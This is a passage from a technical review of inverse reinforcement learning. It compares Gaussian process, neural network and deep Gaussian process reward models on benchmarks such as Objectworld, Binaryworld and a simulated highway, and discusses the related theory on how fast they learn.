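| Maximum entropy with a linear reward | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |
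| Gaussian process (2011) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Variant, 10% negative demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Variant, 30% negative demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Variant, 50% negative demonstrations | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The last 480 demonstrations barely reduced the linear method's loss, so nearly all of its remaining loss was approximation error. The Gaussian process, which is the more expressive model, had far lower loss with 10 demonstrations than the linear method had with 640.

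### Learning from negative demonstrations

To make up for the shortage of demonstrations in bad states, which skilled people avoid, Lee and colleagues added demonstrations from someone who pursues the opposite of the expert's reward. Each demonstrator has a proficiency $l$ between −1 and +1, and the kernel gains an extra factor:

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,|l_i-l_j|\right)$$

The factor is 1 for two experts and −1 for an expert and a fully negative demonstrator. If the negative demonstrator heads for a place, the estimate of the expert's reward there therefore goes down. A demonstrator with a proficiency of zero provides no information about the expert's reward.

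With ten demonstrations, replacing one positive demonstration with a negative one reduced the loss from 0.66 to 0.42, while replacing five raised it to 0.79. Each figure comes from only eight runs, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The results suggest that a few negative examples can help, but they don't show what proportion is best.

The simulation also assumes that the negative demonstrator reverses the expert's whole reward. A person showing a robot how not to clear a table might drop a plate on purpose but wouldn't try to do everything as badly as possible. Someone also has to label each demonstration as positive or negative.

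### The highway task

The second benchmark was a simulated three-lane highway on which every vehicle except the agent's moved at a constant speed. The agent could change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. The other vehicles were cars or motorcycles and belonged to either civilians or the police. The features described the agent's speed and lane and its distances to the nearest vehicles of each type.

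The task was to drive as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The reward is again nonlinear, because driving fast raises it in most places but lowers it near the police.

Levine and colleagues first used 2 to 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps each. The Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the highway where the demonstrations took place, with yes-or-no features, but much better on new highways. The earlier methods had found rewards that led to reasonable driving on the original highway without correctly linking the police to speed.

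They then used 2 to 16 demonstrations from people driving in the simulator. The Gaussian process again came closer to the intended behaviour than the other methods, and its results were similar to those from simulated demonstrations. They took this similarity as a sign that the soft choice model describes human mistakes reasonably well.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The people were trying to follow a driving rule that the researchers had chosen. In a video from Levine and colleagues, for example, a human driver keeps to the speed limit near police cars. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could score the inferred reward against it. But the test covered mistakes in carrying out a simple, explicit rule, and people's own preferences may be less consistent.

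Objectworld and the highway task became standard benchmarks for later methods.

### When a linear reward does better

Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expected maximum entropy inference to do about as well as the Gaussian process when the available features already allow a good linear reward.

In a follow-up, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) adapted the method to continuous movement and built one version with a linear reward and one with a Gaussian process. They tested both on a navigation task where the true reward had a peak in the middle of a plane and four pits around it. Both versions received 25 evenly spaced, bell-shaped features, and a weighted sum of these can reproduce the true reward well. Both learned the correct behaviour, but the linear version needed fewer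 examples.

On a simulated robot arm with two links, they replaced these features with the position of the arm's tip. The reward had a peak surrounded by pits, which no weighted sum of the coordinates can represent, and only the Gaussian process learned it. The extra flexibility is therefore necessary when nobody has found the right features, although it has a drawback when someone already has.

Levine and Koltun also tested the Gaussian process version on three styles of human driving in a more realistic simulator, using sixteen 13-second examples. They had no true reward to compare with, so they measured how closely the learned driving resembled held-out demonstrations. For the aggressive style, the learned driver averaged 158.1 km/h and the human driver 158.2. The match was weaker for the tailgater, where the learned driver averaged 97.5 km/h and the human driver 115.3.

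### Local optima and a convex alternative

When the algorithm learns the kernel's settings, its objective can have several peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point may end on a low one. The problem was worse with Objectworld's continuous distances, because the reward jumps at exactly two or three squares and the ordinary kernel favours gradual changes. For these features, Levine and colleagues used a warped kernel, which stretches the distances around a learned point so that the reward can change quickly there. As this region narrows, small shifts in its location affect the objective less, so the search can stop in the wrong place. They reduced the risk by restarting the search several times from random points.

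Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, developed a variant that is convex once the kernel's settings are fixed, so any local optimum for the rewards is also a global optimum. It uses a separate Gaussian process for each action. For each observed state, it builds a preference graph that ranks the optimal actions equally and above all others. The probability of each ranking depends on the difference in Q-values, and the estimated rewards are those that best explain the rankings under the prior. They chose the kernel's settings by approximating the evidence averaged over rewards, which is closer to the full Occam's razor than the 2011 objective.

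They tested the method on small problems. In a grid world, an agent using the inferred reward reached the demonstrator's goal more often than one using a reward from Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few observations. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape from a valley. The method was given the right action in only half of the states, but the reward it inferred worked about as well as the true one.

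However, the preference graph leaves out how often the walker takes each path. If the observer counts both paths as optimal, the graph ranks them equally, even if the walker takes one more often.

### The missing uncertainty

The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) presents Gaussian process rewards as a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to estimate a posterior over reward functions. The 2011 algorithm starts with a full prior over reward functions but returns a point estimate, using the most probable rewards at the inducing points and the mean everywhere else.

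After the walker avoids lane A three times, the point estimate for lane B is −0.53. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior gives a standard deviation of about 0.93, so there is still a 28% chance that the walker would prefer lane B to the paved road, which the point estimate alone doesn't show.

The zero-mean prior can also make unfamiliar places look safe. If every familiar route has a reward of −1, a place unlike any of the inducing points gets an estimate close to zero and so looks better. Levine and colleagues suggested using the variance to avoid such places or to ask the expert for demonstrations there, but left both to future work.

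### When similar features do not mean similar rewards

The algorithm needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes that places with similar features have similar rewards. It can learn which features to compare and, with the warped kernel, where the reward is likely to change quickly. But it compares places using only the features it receives, so it can't account for the wasps' nest on the path unless one of those features describes it.

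Some rewards depend on a pattern across many features, so changing any one feature can reverse the reward. The kernel then gives a high similarity to two places that differ in a single feature but have opposite rewards, and what the observer learns about one is misleading about the other. The method struggles on a later benchmark, binary world, whose rewards depend on such patterns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) introduced that benchmark along with a model that stacks several Gaussian processes to learn a more useful representation of the features.

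## What do neural network rewards gain, and what do they cost in demonstrations?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A network that turns a state's features into a reward can therefore build new features from them, while the Gaussian process in the previous section can only reweight or stretch the originals.

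*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* credits the first neural reward models to Grubb and Bagnell (2010) and Bradley (2010), who built on margin-based methods. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) instead combined a neural network with maximum entropy inference.

### Passing the error back through the network

Their algorithm repeats five steps:

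1. Run the network on the features of every state to get a reward for each.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations to find the policy for those rewards.
3. Calculate how often someone following that policy would visit each state.
4. Subtract these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations.
5. Pass the difference back through the network and adjust its weights.

The last step uses backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network affects its output. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the slope of the log-likelihood is

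$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \left(\text{observed visits to } s - \text{expected visits to } s\right)\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

If the demonstrations visit a state more often than expected under the policy, the update raises that state's reward. With a linear reward, the derivative on the right is the state's features, and the formula reduces to the observed feature totals minus the expected ones.

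The ten walks home, nine dry and one muddy, can illustrate one update of a network with a single hidden unit. The network gives each path the reward $w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 \times \text{mud})$, starting from $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. The muddy path has a reward of −0.5 and the dry path 0, so the model predicts a muddy walk 38% of the time. The walker takes one only 10% of the time, so the error, observed minus predicted, is −0.28. The derivative of the muddy path's reward is 1 with respect to $w_2$ and −0.5 with respect to $w_1$. With a step size of 1, each weight changes by the error times its derivative, so $w_2$ becomes −0.78 and $w_1$ becomes 1.14. This lowers the muddy path's reward to −0.89 and the predicted chance of a muddy walk to 29%.

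Only the product of the two weights affects the reward, so many pairs of weights fit the demonstrations equally well. The likelihood no longer has a single peak as the weights vary, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

### Running cost

The Gaussian process algorithm slows down as demonstrations are added, because its inducing points include every state visited in the demonstrations. A thousand paths of eight steps could visit 8,000 different states. The matrix inversion in each update would then take about 240,000 times as much computation as with 128 inducing points. Even after training, calculating the reward of a new state requires comparing it with every inducing point.

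A network's size doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so a trained network takes the same time to calculate a reward whether it learned from ten demonstrations or ten million. Wulfmeier and colleagues considered this the main advantage of their method. The rest of the algorithm is no faster, though, because both methods still have to solve a planning problem at every update.

### Why Binaryworld defeats a distance-based kernel

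To test more complex rewards, Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced Binaryworld, a grid in which every square is randomly blue or red. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version with 32 by 32 squares and the same five actions as Objectworld. The features of a square are the colours of the nine squares in the 3 by 3 block centred on it, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

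Changing one red square to blue in a four-blue pattern reverses its reward. But two four-blue patterns can differ in eight of the nine squares and still have the same reward. The table gives the number of patterns at each distance from any given four-blue pattern. The correlations come from the squared exponential kernel with equal weights on all features.

| Squares that differ | Correlation | Patterns with reward +1 | Patterns with reward −1 |
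|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The correlations with patterns that share the reward add up to 17.6, and those with patterns that have the opposite reward add up to 17.5, so similarity is almost useless for predicting the sign of the reward. A Gaussian process does worse than these nearly equal sums suggest, because it fits a smooth function to values that keep alternating. Given the exact rewards of the other 511 patterns, a Gaussian process with this kernel would predict about −35 for a four-blue pattern.

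The algorithm can avoid such errors by learning much larger feature weights, so that it treats patterns differing in a single square as unrelated. But it then has to learn each pattern's reward separately, and it can't simplify the problem by dropping features because all nine matter equally.

Linear rewards fail too. The best weighted sum of the nine colours accounts for only 5.5% of the variance in reward across the 512 patterns. Whether the number of blue squares is even or odd accounts for 49%.

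Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux prove a related result about that even-or-odd rule, known as parity, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. A sum of equally wide Gaussian kernels centred on possible patterns needs at least $2^{d-1}$ kernels to reproduce parity for $d$ binary features, or 256 for nine features. The theorem doesn't cover Binaryworld directly, because about half of its patterns have a reward of zero. But the Gaussian process reward has the same form, a sum of kernels centred on observed patterns. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a rule can be simple to describe yet vary too much for such a method to learn from a few examples.

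A small network can represent the Binaryworld rule by counting. If $n$ is the number of blue squares and $(x)_+$ means $x$ when positive and 0 otherwise, the reward is exactly

$$r = (n-3)_+ - 3(n-4)_+ + 3(n-5)_+ - (n-6)_+$$

Each term corresponds to one hidden unit that gives all nine squares the same weight, so four units are enough. Once the network has learned to count blue squares, what it learns from one four-blue pattern applies to the other 125. But training won't necessarily find the rule just because the network can represent it, and the equal weights aren't built into the network.

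### What the comparison found

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and tested it against the Gaussian process on both benchmarks. Their simulated demonstrator followed the optimal policy but took a random action 30% of the time.

On Objectworld, the Gaussian process found a good reward from only a few demonstrations. The network needed more but eventually performed about as well, in the original grid and in new ones. It was also slightly more prone to overfitting than the Gaussian process when the grid included colours that didn't affect the reward. The reward in Objectworld depends on distance to objects, so the assumption built into the Gaussian process's kernel is largely correct, while the network has to learn the same structure from data.

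On Binaryworld, the network had a lower expected value difference than the Gaussian process. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward map accurately. The Gaussian process assigned correct rewards to only some of the patterns in the demonstrations and incorrect rewards to patterns absent from them, and its reward map was too smooth.

Jin and colleagues later found that the Gaussian process performed satisfactorily on the Binaryworld grid where it was trained but much worse on new grids, as one would expect if it learned patterns one at a time. A grid of 1,024 squares contains each of the 512 patterns only twice on average, and about 70 of them don't appear at all. A method that can't generalise between patterns couldn't learn the rewards of those missing patterns from any number of demonstrations in that grid.

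Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the hand-made features, so the input shows only what is in each square and the network has to learn distances and neighbourhoods. The first two of its five layers combine each square with its neighbours. This network had more weights to fit and so needed even more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the version with features as the number of demonstrations grew. It couldn't have done better than that version, because the true reward is calculated from exactly those features.

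They expected the extra demand for data to become unimportant as robots collect data by themselves. A robot can record more of its surroundings that way, but it can't produce more demonstrations of what a particular person wants. Their other suggestion was to train the early layers on unlabelled data first, which would leave less for the demonstrations to determine. (A later section covers networks trained on many related tasks.)

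### Thirty demonstrations and many robot trials

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained neural rewards on far fewer demonstrations. They describe preferences by a cost $c$, which is a negative reward. Their robots' movements were too complex for the exact planning step, so they estimated the normalising constant $Z$ from $M$ trajectories that the robot tried out itself:

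$$\text{loss} = \text{average cost of the demonstrations} + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-c(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability density with which the robot's policy produced trajectory $\tau_j$. Dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The algorithm alternates between improving the cost function and improving the policy, so the robot increasingly tries trajectories to which the current cost function assigns a low cost. These trajectories contribute most to $Z$.

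In a simulated peg-insertion task, the network had about 16,000 parameters and learned from at most 32 demonstrations. The worst-case formula from an earlier section would require about 1.8 million. Finn and colleagues made up part of the difference by penalizing abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory and demonstrations in which the cost does not fall steadily. The second penalty assumes that the person is making continuous progress towards a goal.

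They then guided a real robot's arm through two tasks, placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup, with 25 to 30 demonstrations of each. For pouring, the network received visual features that another network had learned from unlabelled camera images. The table shows how often each approach succeeded with new target positions.

| Task and cost model | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
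|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler quadratic cost | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The pouring task needed an expressive cost function, but the one the network learned worked poorly when the robot reused it for a new cup position. The robot usually succeeded only if it kept updating the cost function while practising with the new position. Finn and colleagues concluded that the cost functions learned for complex tasks explained the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the cost function. As with Abbeel and Ng's method, this gets the task done without revealing the person's preferences. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn cost functions directly from image pixels and found the problem too underdetermined.

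### Adversarial methods

Ho and Ermon took the idea of learning from the robot's own trials further in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from those of the learner's policy, and train the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. They report that the method needs little expert data but about as many interactions with the environment as training the expert from a known reward. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) attributes the small amount of expert data needed partly to the unlimited supply of examples from the learner. These let the classifier learn very precisely how the learner behaves, which makes it easier to identify what the expert does differently.

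The classifier can also supply a reward. If $D$ is its estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrations, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives the reward used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as

$$r = \log D - \log(1-D)$$

A step with $D = 0.9$ therefore has a reward of 2.2. With an ordinary classifier, this reward disappears if training succeeds, because $D$ is then 0.5 everywhere and the reward is zero. Fu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, solved this by giving the classifier a particular form:

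$$D = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is a learned function and $\pi$ is the learner's policy. When $D$ reaches 0.5, $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, one of the rewards in the feasible set. To choose a more useful reward from the set, the method splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, the resulting reward carries over to changed environments better than Ho and Ermon's. Separating the two parts correctly requires further assumptions, mainly that the true reward depends only on the state.

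Researchers have applied adversarial methods to language models, using experts' written answers as demonstrations. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model learns to reason toward expert-like answers while a critic learns to distinguish its answers from the expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds the model's own solutions to the classifier's training data, as positive examples if they reach the expert's final answer and negative ones if they don't. This provides more training examples from a limited set of demonstrations, but it requires a final answer to check against, which most preferences don't have.

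An observer without such an answer can still choose more informative demonstrations. Villin and colleagues prove that the error of their active method falls at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

### When demonstrations are plentiful

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied the 2015 method to a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. Over a year, 13 drivers produced more than 25,000 trajectories, and the network learned a cost map directly from laser scans. The trajectories were about 15 metres long and came from roughly 120 kilometres of driving, so they overlapped heavily and contained less independent information than the same number of separate trajectories would.

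The researchers set each cost map's threshold so that it accepted none of the artificial routes that led to collisions. Their hand-designed map then rejected 44% of the routes that people had driven, compared with 21% for the best network. With a miscalibrated sensor, these figures rose to 97% and 53%. A simpler network rejected 47% even with correct calibration, so plentiful data didn't make up for an unsuitable design. All the networks also blurred the costs around obstacles, because the drivers had mostly kept to the middle of the path.

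*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used 110 million trips. It compares several reward models for driving in nine metropolitan areas. The table shows how often each model's best route exactly matched the driver's, and the average negative log-likelihood of the drivers' routes (lower is better). The weight counts are for the worldwide versions of the models.

| Reward model | Weights | Exact matches | Negative log-likelihood |
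|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | – |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| One weight per link in the road network | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one weight per link | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

Replacing the linear reward with a neural network added less than one percentage point, while giving each road segment its own weight added almost four. Separate weights need many more trips, but they are practical here because an average drive covers about 100 segments. That gives roughly 30 observations per weight, although busy roads get far more than quiet ones. A penalty also keeps each weight at zero unless the data support changing it.

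Some of the improvement came from compensating for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that road, which offset the error. This reward improves the suggested routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers place special value on the road. According to the study, the model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

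Planning still required a lot of computation, even with a simple reward model. To reduce it, the researchers applied soft choice only to the first ten steps and assumed the best route after that. This method trained 70% faster than maximum entropy inference and was slightly more accurate, possibly because people also consider alternatives mainly for the near future. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The model raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, which is the 16% relative improvement reported for driving.

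The worldwide model consists of separate regional models, each of which pools the trips of everyone who travels in its region. These models did worse outside their own regions, which suggests that preferences vary from place to place. The study leaves personalisation to future work. A personalised model would have to learn how one driver differs from the others using only that driver's trips.

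## Can a deep Gaussian process be expressive and still need few demonstrations?

A deep Gaussian process is meant to build new features, as a neural network does, while needing fewer demonstrations than a neural network, as a single Gaussian process does. It stacks Gaussian processes so that the outputs of one are the inputs of the next. The lower layers can then form features, while a prior on every layer still favours smooth functions.

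Suppose the council spreads gravel on some of the muddy lanes, and the walker minds only the mud that shows above it. Lane A has one inch of mud and no gravel. Lane C has four inches of mud and three inches of gravel, so the walker dislikes both lanes equally. With a squared exponential kernel on mud and gravel, the rewards of the two lanes have a correlation of $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001, and the observer has to learn about each lane separately. If a first layer has learned the feature "mud minus gravel", both lanes have a value of 1, so the correlation is 1. The feature weights in the 2011 algorithm can't achieve this, because the only way to make lanes A and C similar is to ignore both mud and gravel.

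### From features to choices

Jin and colleagues published the first version of a reward model built this way in 2015, and Jin and colleagues presented the final version at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2017. The model goes from features to choices in four steps:

1. A first set of Gaussian processes turns the observed features $x$ of each state into latent features $b$, which nobody observes. Each latent feature has its own Gaussian process.
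2. Random noise with variance $1/\lambda$ turns $b$ into a slightly blurred copy, $d$.
3. Another Gaussian process turns $d$ into the reward $r$.
4. The soft Bellman equations turn the rewards into action probabilities, as in maximum entropy inference.

The probability of everything at once is therefore a product with one factor for each step:

$$P(\text{demonstrations}, r, d, b \mid x) = P(\text{demonstrations} \mid r)\; P(r \mid d)\; P(d \mid b)\; P(b \mid x)$$

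The blurred copy may look redundant, but it keeps the two Gaussian processes apart, so an approximation can deal with them separately.

An extra layer could help on Binaryworld, a benchmark where a single Gaussian process fails. If the first layer learned to count the blue squares in each pattern, the second would have to learn rewards for only ten possible counts instead of 512 patterns. Counting is a weighted sum with equal weights, a very smooth function, so the first layer's prior favours it over most alternatives. The demonstrations must contain enough information for the model to learn the count, since the observer doesn't supply it.

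### Variational inference

An exact Bayesian method would average over every possible set of latent features and rewards, weighting each by how well it explains the demonstrations. This average has no closed form. The kernel of the second Gaussian process depends on the outputs of the first, so the rewards are no longer jointly Gaussian once we average over the latent features.

The usual remedy is variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and makes $q$ as close to the posterior as possible. If $z$ stands for all the hidden quantities, then for any choice of $q$

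$$\log P(\text{data}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log P(\text{data} \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\right)}_{\text{lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}\right)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the evidence and doesn't depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first two terms on the right can't exceed the log evidence. Raising this lower bound therefore brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The bound also resembles the Bayesian Occam's razor, since it increases with better fit to the data and decreases as $q$ diverges from the prior.

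The walker's three dry walks show how tight the bound can be. With a standard Gaussian prior on the value gap, the log evidence is −1.660. If we use the prior as $q$, the bound is −2.42. The best Gaussian $q$ has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.80, and it raises the bound to −1.661, almost equal to the log evidence.

A workable version of this method already existed for deep Gaussian processes with observed outputs and Gaussian noise. In that case, the expected fit depends only on averages of the kernel's values, which have formulas for common kernels. But an observer of behaviour never sees the rewards. The probability of a single action depends on the reward of every state the person might reach afterwards, through repeated logarithms of sums of exponentials. Nobody has a formula for averaging these logarithms over Gaussian rewards. Sampling could estimate the average, but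 the algorithm would have to solve a new planning problem for each sample.

### Which quantities keep their uncertainty

Jin and colleagues made the calculation possible by not modeling uncertainty about the quantities that enter the planning problem. They used inducing points for both layers, with latent features $v$ at the first layer's points and rewards $u$ at the second layer's.

| Quantity | What the approximation uses |
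|---|---|
| Latent features at the inducing points, $v$ | A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $G$ |
| Latent features in every state, $b$ | The Gaussian distribution that follows from $v$ |
| Blurred latent features, $d$ | A single value, the mean of $b$ |
| Rewards at the inducing points, $u$ | A single value |
| Rewards in every state, $r$ | A single value, calculated from $u$ and $d$ |

Only the latent features keep a distribution. With a tilde marking each single value, the algorithm maximises

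$$\log P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \tilde r) \;+\; \log P(\tilde u) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\left(q(v) \,\|\, P(v)\right) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log P(\tilde d \mid b)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The algorithm improves this fit by passing the difference between observed and expected visits back through both layers, much as in a neural network.

The second term is the Gaussian process prior on the rewards, which has the same two parts as in the 2011 algorithm.

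The third term charges for latent features that depart from their own prior. With one inducing point and a prior variance of 1, the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + G - 1 - \log G\right)$$

This is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $G = 1$, and about 2.7 if $\mu = 2$ and $G = 0.1$. A latent feature that doesn't help explain the demonstrations therefore tends to return to its prior mean of zero.

The last term links the layers. Because $\tilde d$ is the mean of $b$, the term simplifies for each latent feature to

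$$\frac{n}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s} \mathrm{Var}\left[b(s)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of states. It charges for states whose latent features remain uncertain. Suppose we knew the latent feature exactly at an inducing point. A state with a correlation of 0.61 to that point would still have a variance of 0.63, which costs 3.2 at $\lambda = 10$. With a correlation of 0.95 the cost is only 0.5. The term thus favours first-layer kernels under which a few inducing points determine the latent features everywhere.

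Jin and colleagues describe the result as an approximate Bayesian treatment of the feature space that guards against overfitting. The last two terms discourage needlessly complicated features, but the remaining uncertainty is a poor measure of how much the demonstrations have revealed. The covariance $G$ appears only in those two terms, because the fit depends on a single reward. In the simplest case, with one state and a prior variance of 1, the best value is $G = 1/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 9$ that gives a standard deviation of 0.32 whether the observer has seen three walks or three hundred. The demonstrations can affect $G$ only indirectly, by changing the kernel's settings or the inducing points.

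Using single values also weakens the claim that the objective is a lower bound on the evidence. The entropy of $q$ falls by 2.3 each time $q$ becomes ten times narrower in one direction, so the true bound is minus infinity when $q$ is a single point. The objective omits this infinite term and is closer to the penalised fit of the 2011 algorithm than to a full comparison of models. It also needs a penalty or a fixed variance to stop the rewards from shrinking to zero.

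To predict the reward in a new state, the algorithm calculates the mean of each latent feature and then the mean reward for those features, which again gives a point estimate.

### Results on the benchmarks

Jin and colleagues tested the model on Objectworld with 64 demonstrations, on Binaryworld with 128, and on the highway task. They measured expected value difference in the environments where the demonstrations took place and in new ones. The deep model outperformed earlier methods, including the 2011 Gaussian process. Their plots show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences.

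The deep model improved most clearly on a single Gaussian process in the Binaryworld transfer tests, where its advantage carried over to new grids and the single Gaussian process did badly. This is good evidence that the first layer learned something general about the patterns, since memorising the training squares wouldn't have helped on new grids. In Objectworld, the 2011 algorithm already did so well with 16 paths that a second layer could add little.

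The evidence that a deep Gaussian process needs *few* demonstrations is weaker. Demonstrations can be any length, so you can't tell from their number alone how much the observer saw. The sample run in *dgp irl*, a public implementation of the method, uses eight demonstrations on a Binaryworld grid of 12 by 12 squares. Each demonstration lasts 144 steps, so the observer sees 1,152 actions, an average of eight per square. A person showing a robot how to clear a table three times provides far less coverage.

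The sample run is more demanding when judged by coverage of patterns rather than squares, because a grid of that size contains at most 144 of the 512 patterns. In a second random grid, roughly three quarters of the squares would have a pattern that never occurred in the first, so a method has to generalise to do well on the second grid.

The demonstrations also came from simulated agents, whose behaviour is much easier to model than a person's. The hidden reward was an exact function of the features in every case, and the choice model suited how the agents acted. None of the tests measured how well the method works for someone whose preferences depend on things the features leave out.

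The most useful test would be a comparison with neural networks, since a deep Gaussian process is meant to learn features from less data than a network needs. The main text of the paper doesn't include one. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network also succeeds on Binaryworld with 128 demonstrations, so the test would be to reduce the number to 32, 16 or 8 and see which model fails first.

### A theorem in favour of depth

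There is also a theoretical argument for stacking Gaussian processes. It concerns ordinary regression, in which the learner sees $n$ inputs together with their outputs and each output includes random noise. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, studied functions of the form

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_d) = h\left(g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)\right)$$

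in which $h$ and every $g_i$ take a single input and can't change faster than that input does. Binaryworld's reward has the same structure, with the sum counting blue squares and $h$ turning the count into a reward. (The theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because it assumes inputs that vary continuously.)

They proved that, for any Gaussian process with a mean of zero and a kernel chosen in advance, some function of this form leads to an error of at least a constant times

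$$n^{-\frac{2+d}{4+4d}}$$

The error is the root-mean-square distance between the true function and the estimate. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$, and a carefully calibrated deep Gaussian process matches that rate up to logarithmic factors. The two exponents are equal at $d = 2$, so the theorem proves an advantage only for three or more inputs.

With ten inputs, the exponent for a single Gaussian process is $-12/44$, or $-3/11$. The next table gives the $n$ at which each rate reaches a given error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

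| Method, with ten inputs | Rate | n for an error of 0.1 | n for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated deep Gaussian process | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Any zero-mean Gaussian process, at best | $n^{-3/11}$ | 4,600 | 22 million |
| Gaussian process built from wavelets, at best | $n^{-1/12}$ | 1 trillion | $10^{24}$ |

The last row comes from a second theorem in the same paper, about kernels built from wavelets, which are short, localised waves. For these kernels the rate is $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, which becomes arbitrarily slow as the number of inputs $d$ grows. The general bound never gets slower than $n^{-1/4}$, so it can't show more than a tenfold difference at an error of 0.1. Giordano and colleagues conjecture that the general bound understates how slowly single Gaussian processes learn, but it is still unknown whether all of them are as slow as those with wavelet kernels.

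The results also affect error bars. For some functions of this form, a single Gaussian process's estimate has to be far off, so its error bars for the whole function are either much wider than necessary or too narrow to contain the true function.

### Why a single kernel falls behind

Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*, derived the faster rate. For a function made of several pieces, the rate depends on the hardest piece to learn. If a piece takes $t$ inputs and has smoothness $\beta$, and the pieces after it don't amplify its errors, it contributes

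$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{2\beta + t}}$$

Here $\beta = 1$ for a function that can't change faster than its inputs, and higher values mean smoother functions. Each $g_i$ and $h$ takes one input, which gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. The addition in the middle takes ten inputs but is smooth enough that it doesn't worsen the rate. A function of ten inputs with $\beta = 1$ and no further structure has a rate of $n^{-1/12}$, the same as in the bottom row of the table. A deep prior can exploit the simple parts that make up a complicated function.

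One of the two proofs in Giordano and colleagues that a single Gaussian process can't do this reduces the problem to estimating a long list of numbers, only one of which isn't zero. Suppose there are 100 numbers, one of them is 5, and the learner sees each with noise of standard deviation 1. With a fixed kernel, the estimate is a linear function of the data, which here means multiplying each observation by a factor chosen beforehand. Since the learner doesn't know which number is 5, every observation gets the same factor. The best factor is 0.2, and the expected squared errors then add up to 20. The total is only about 4.3 if the learner instead keeps observations larger than 3 in absolute value and sets the others to zero, which isn't a linear rule because the factor depends on the observation's value.

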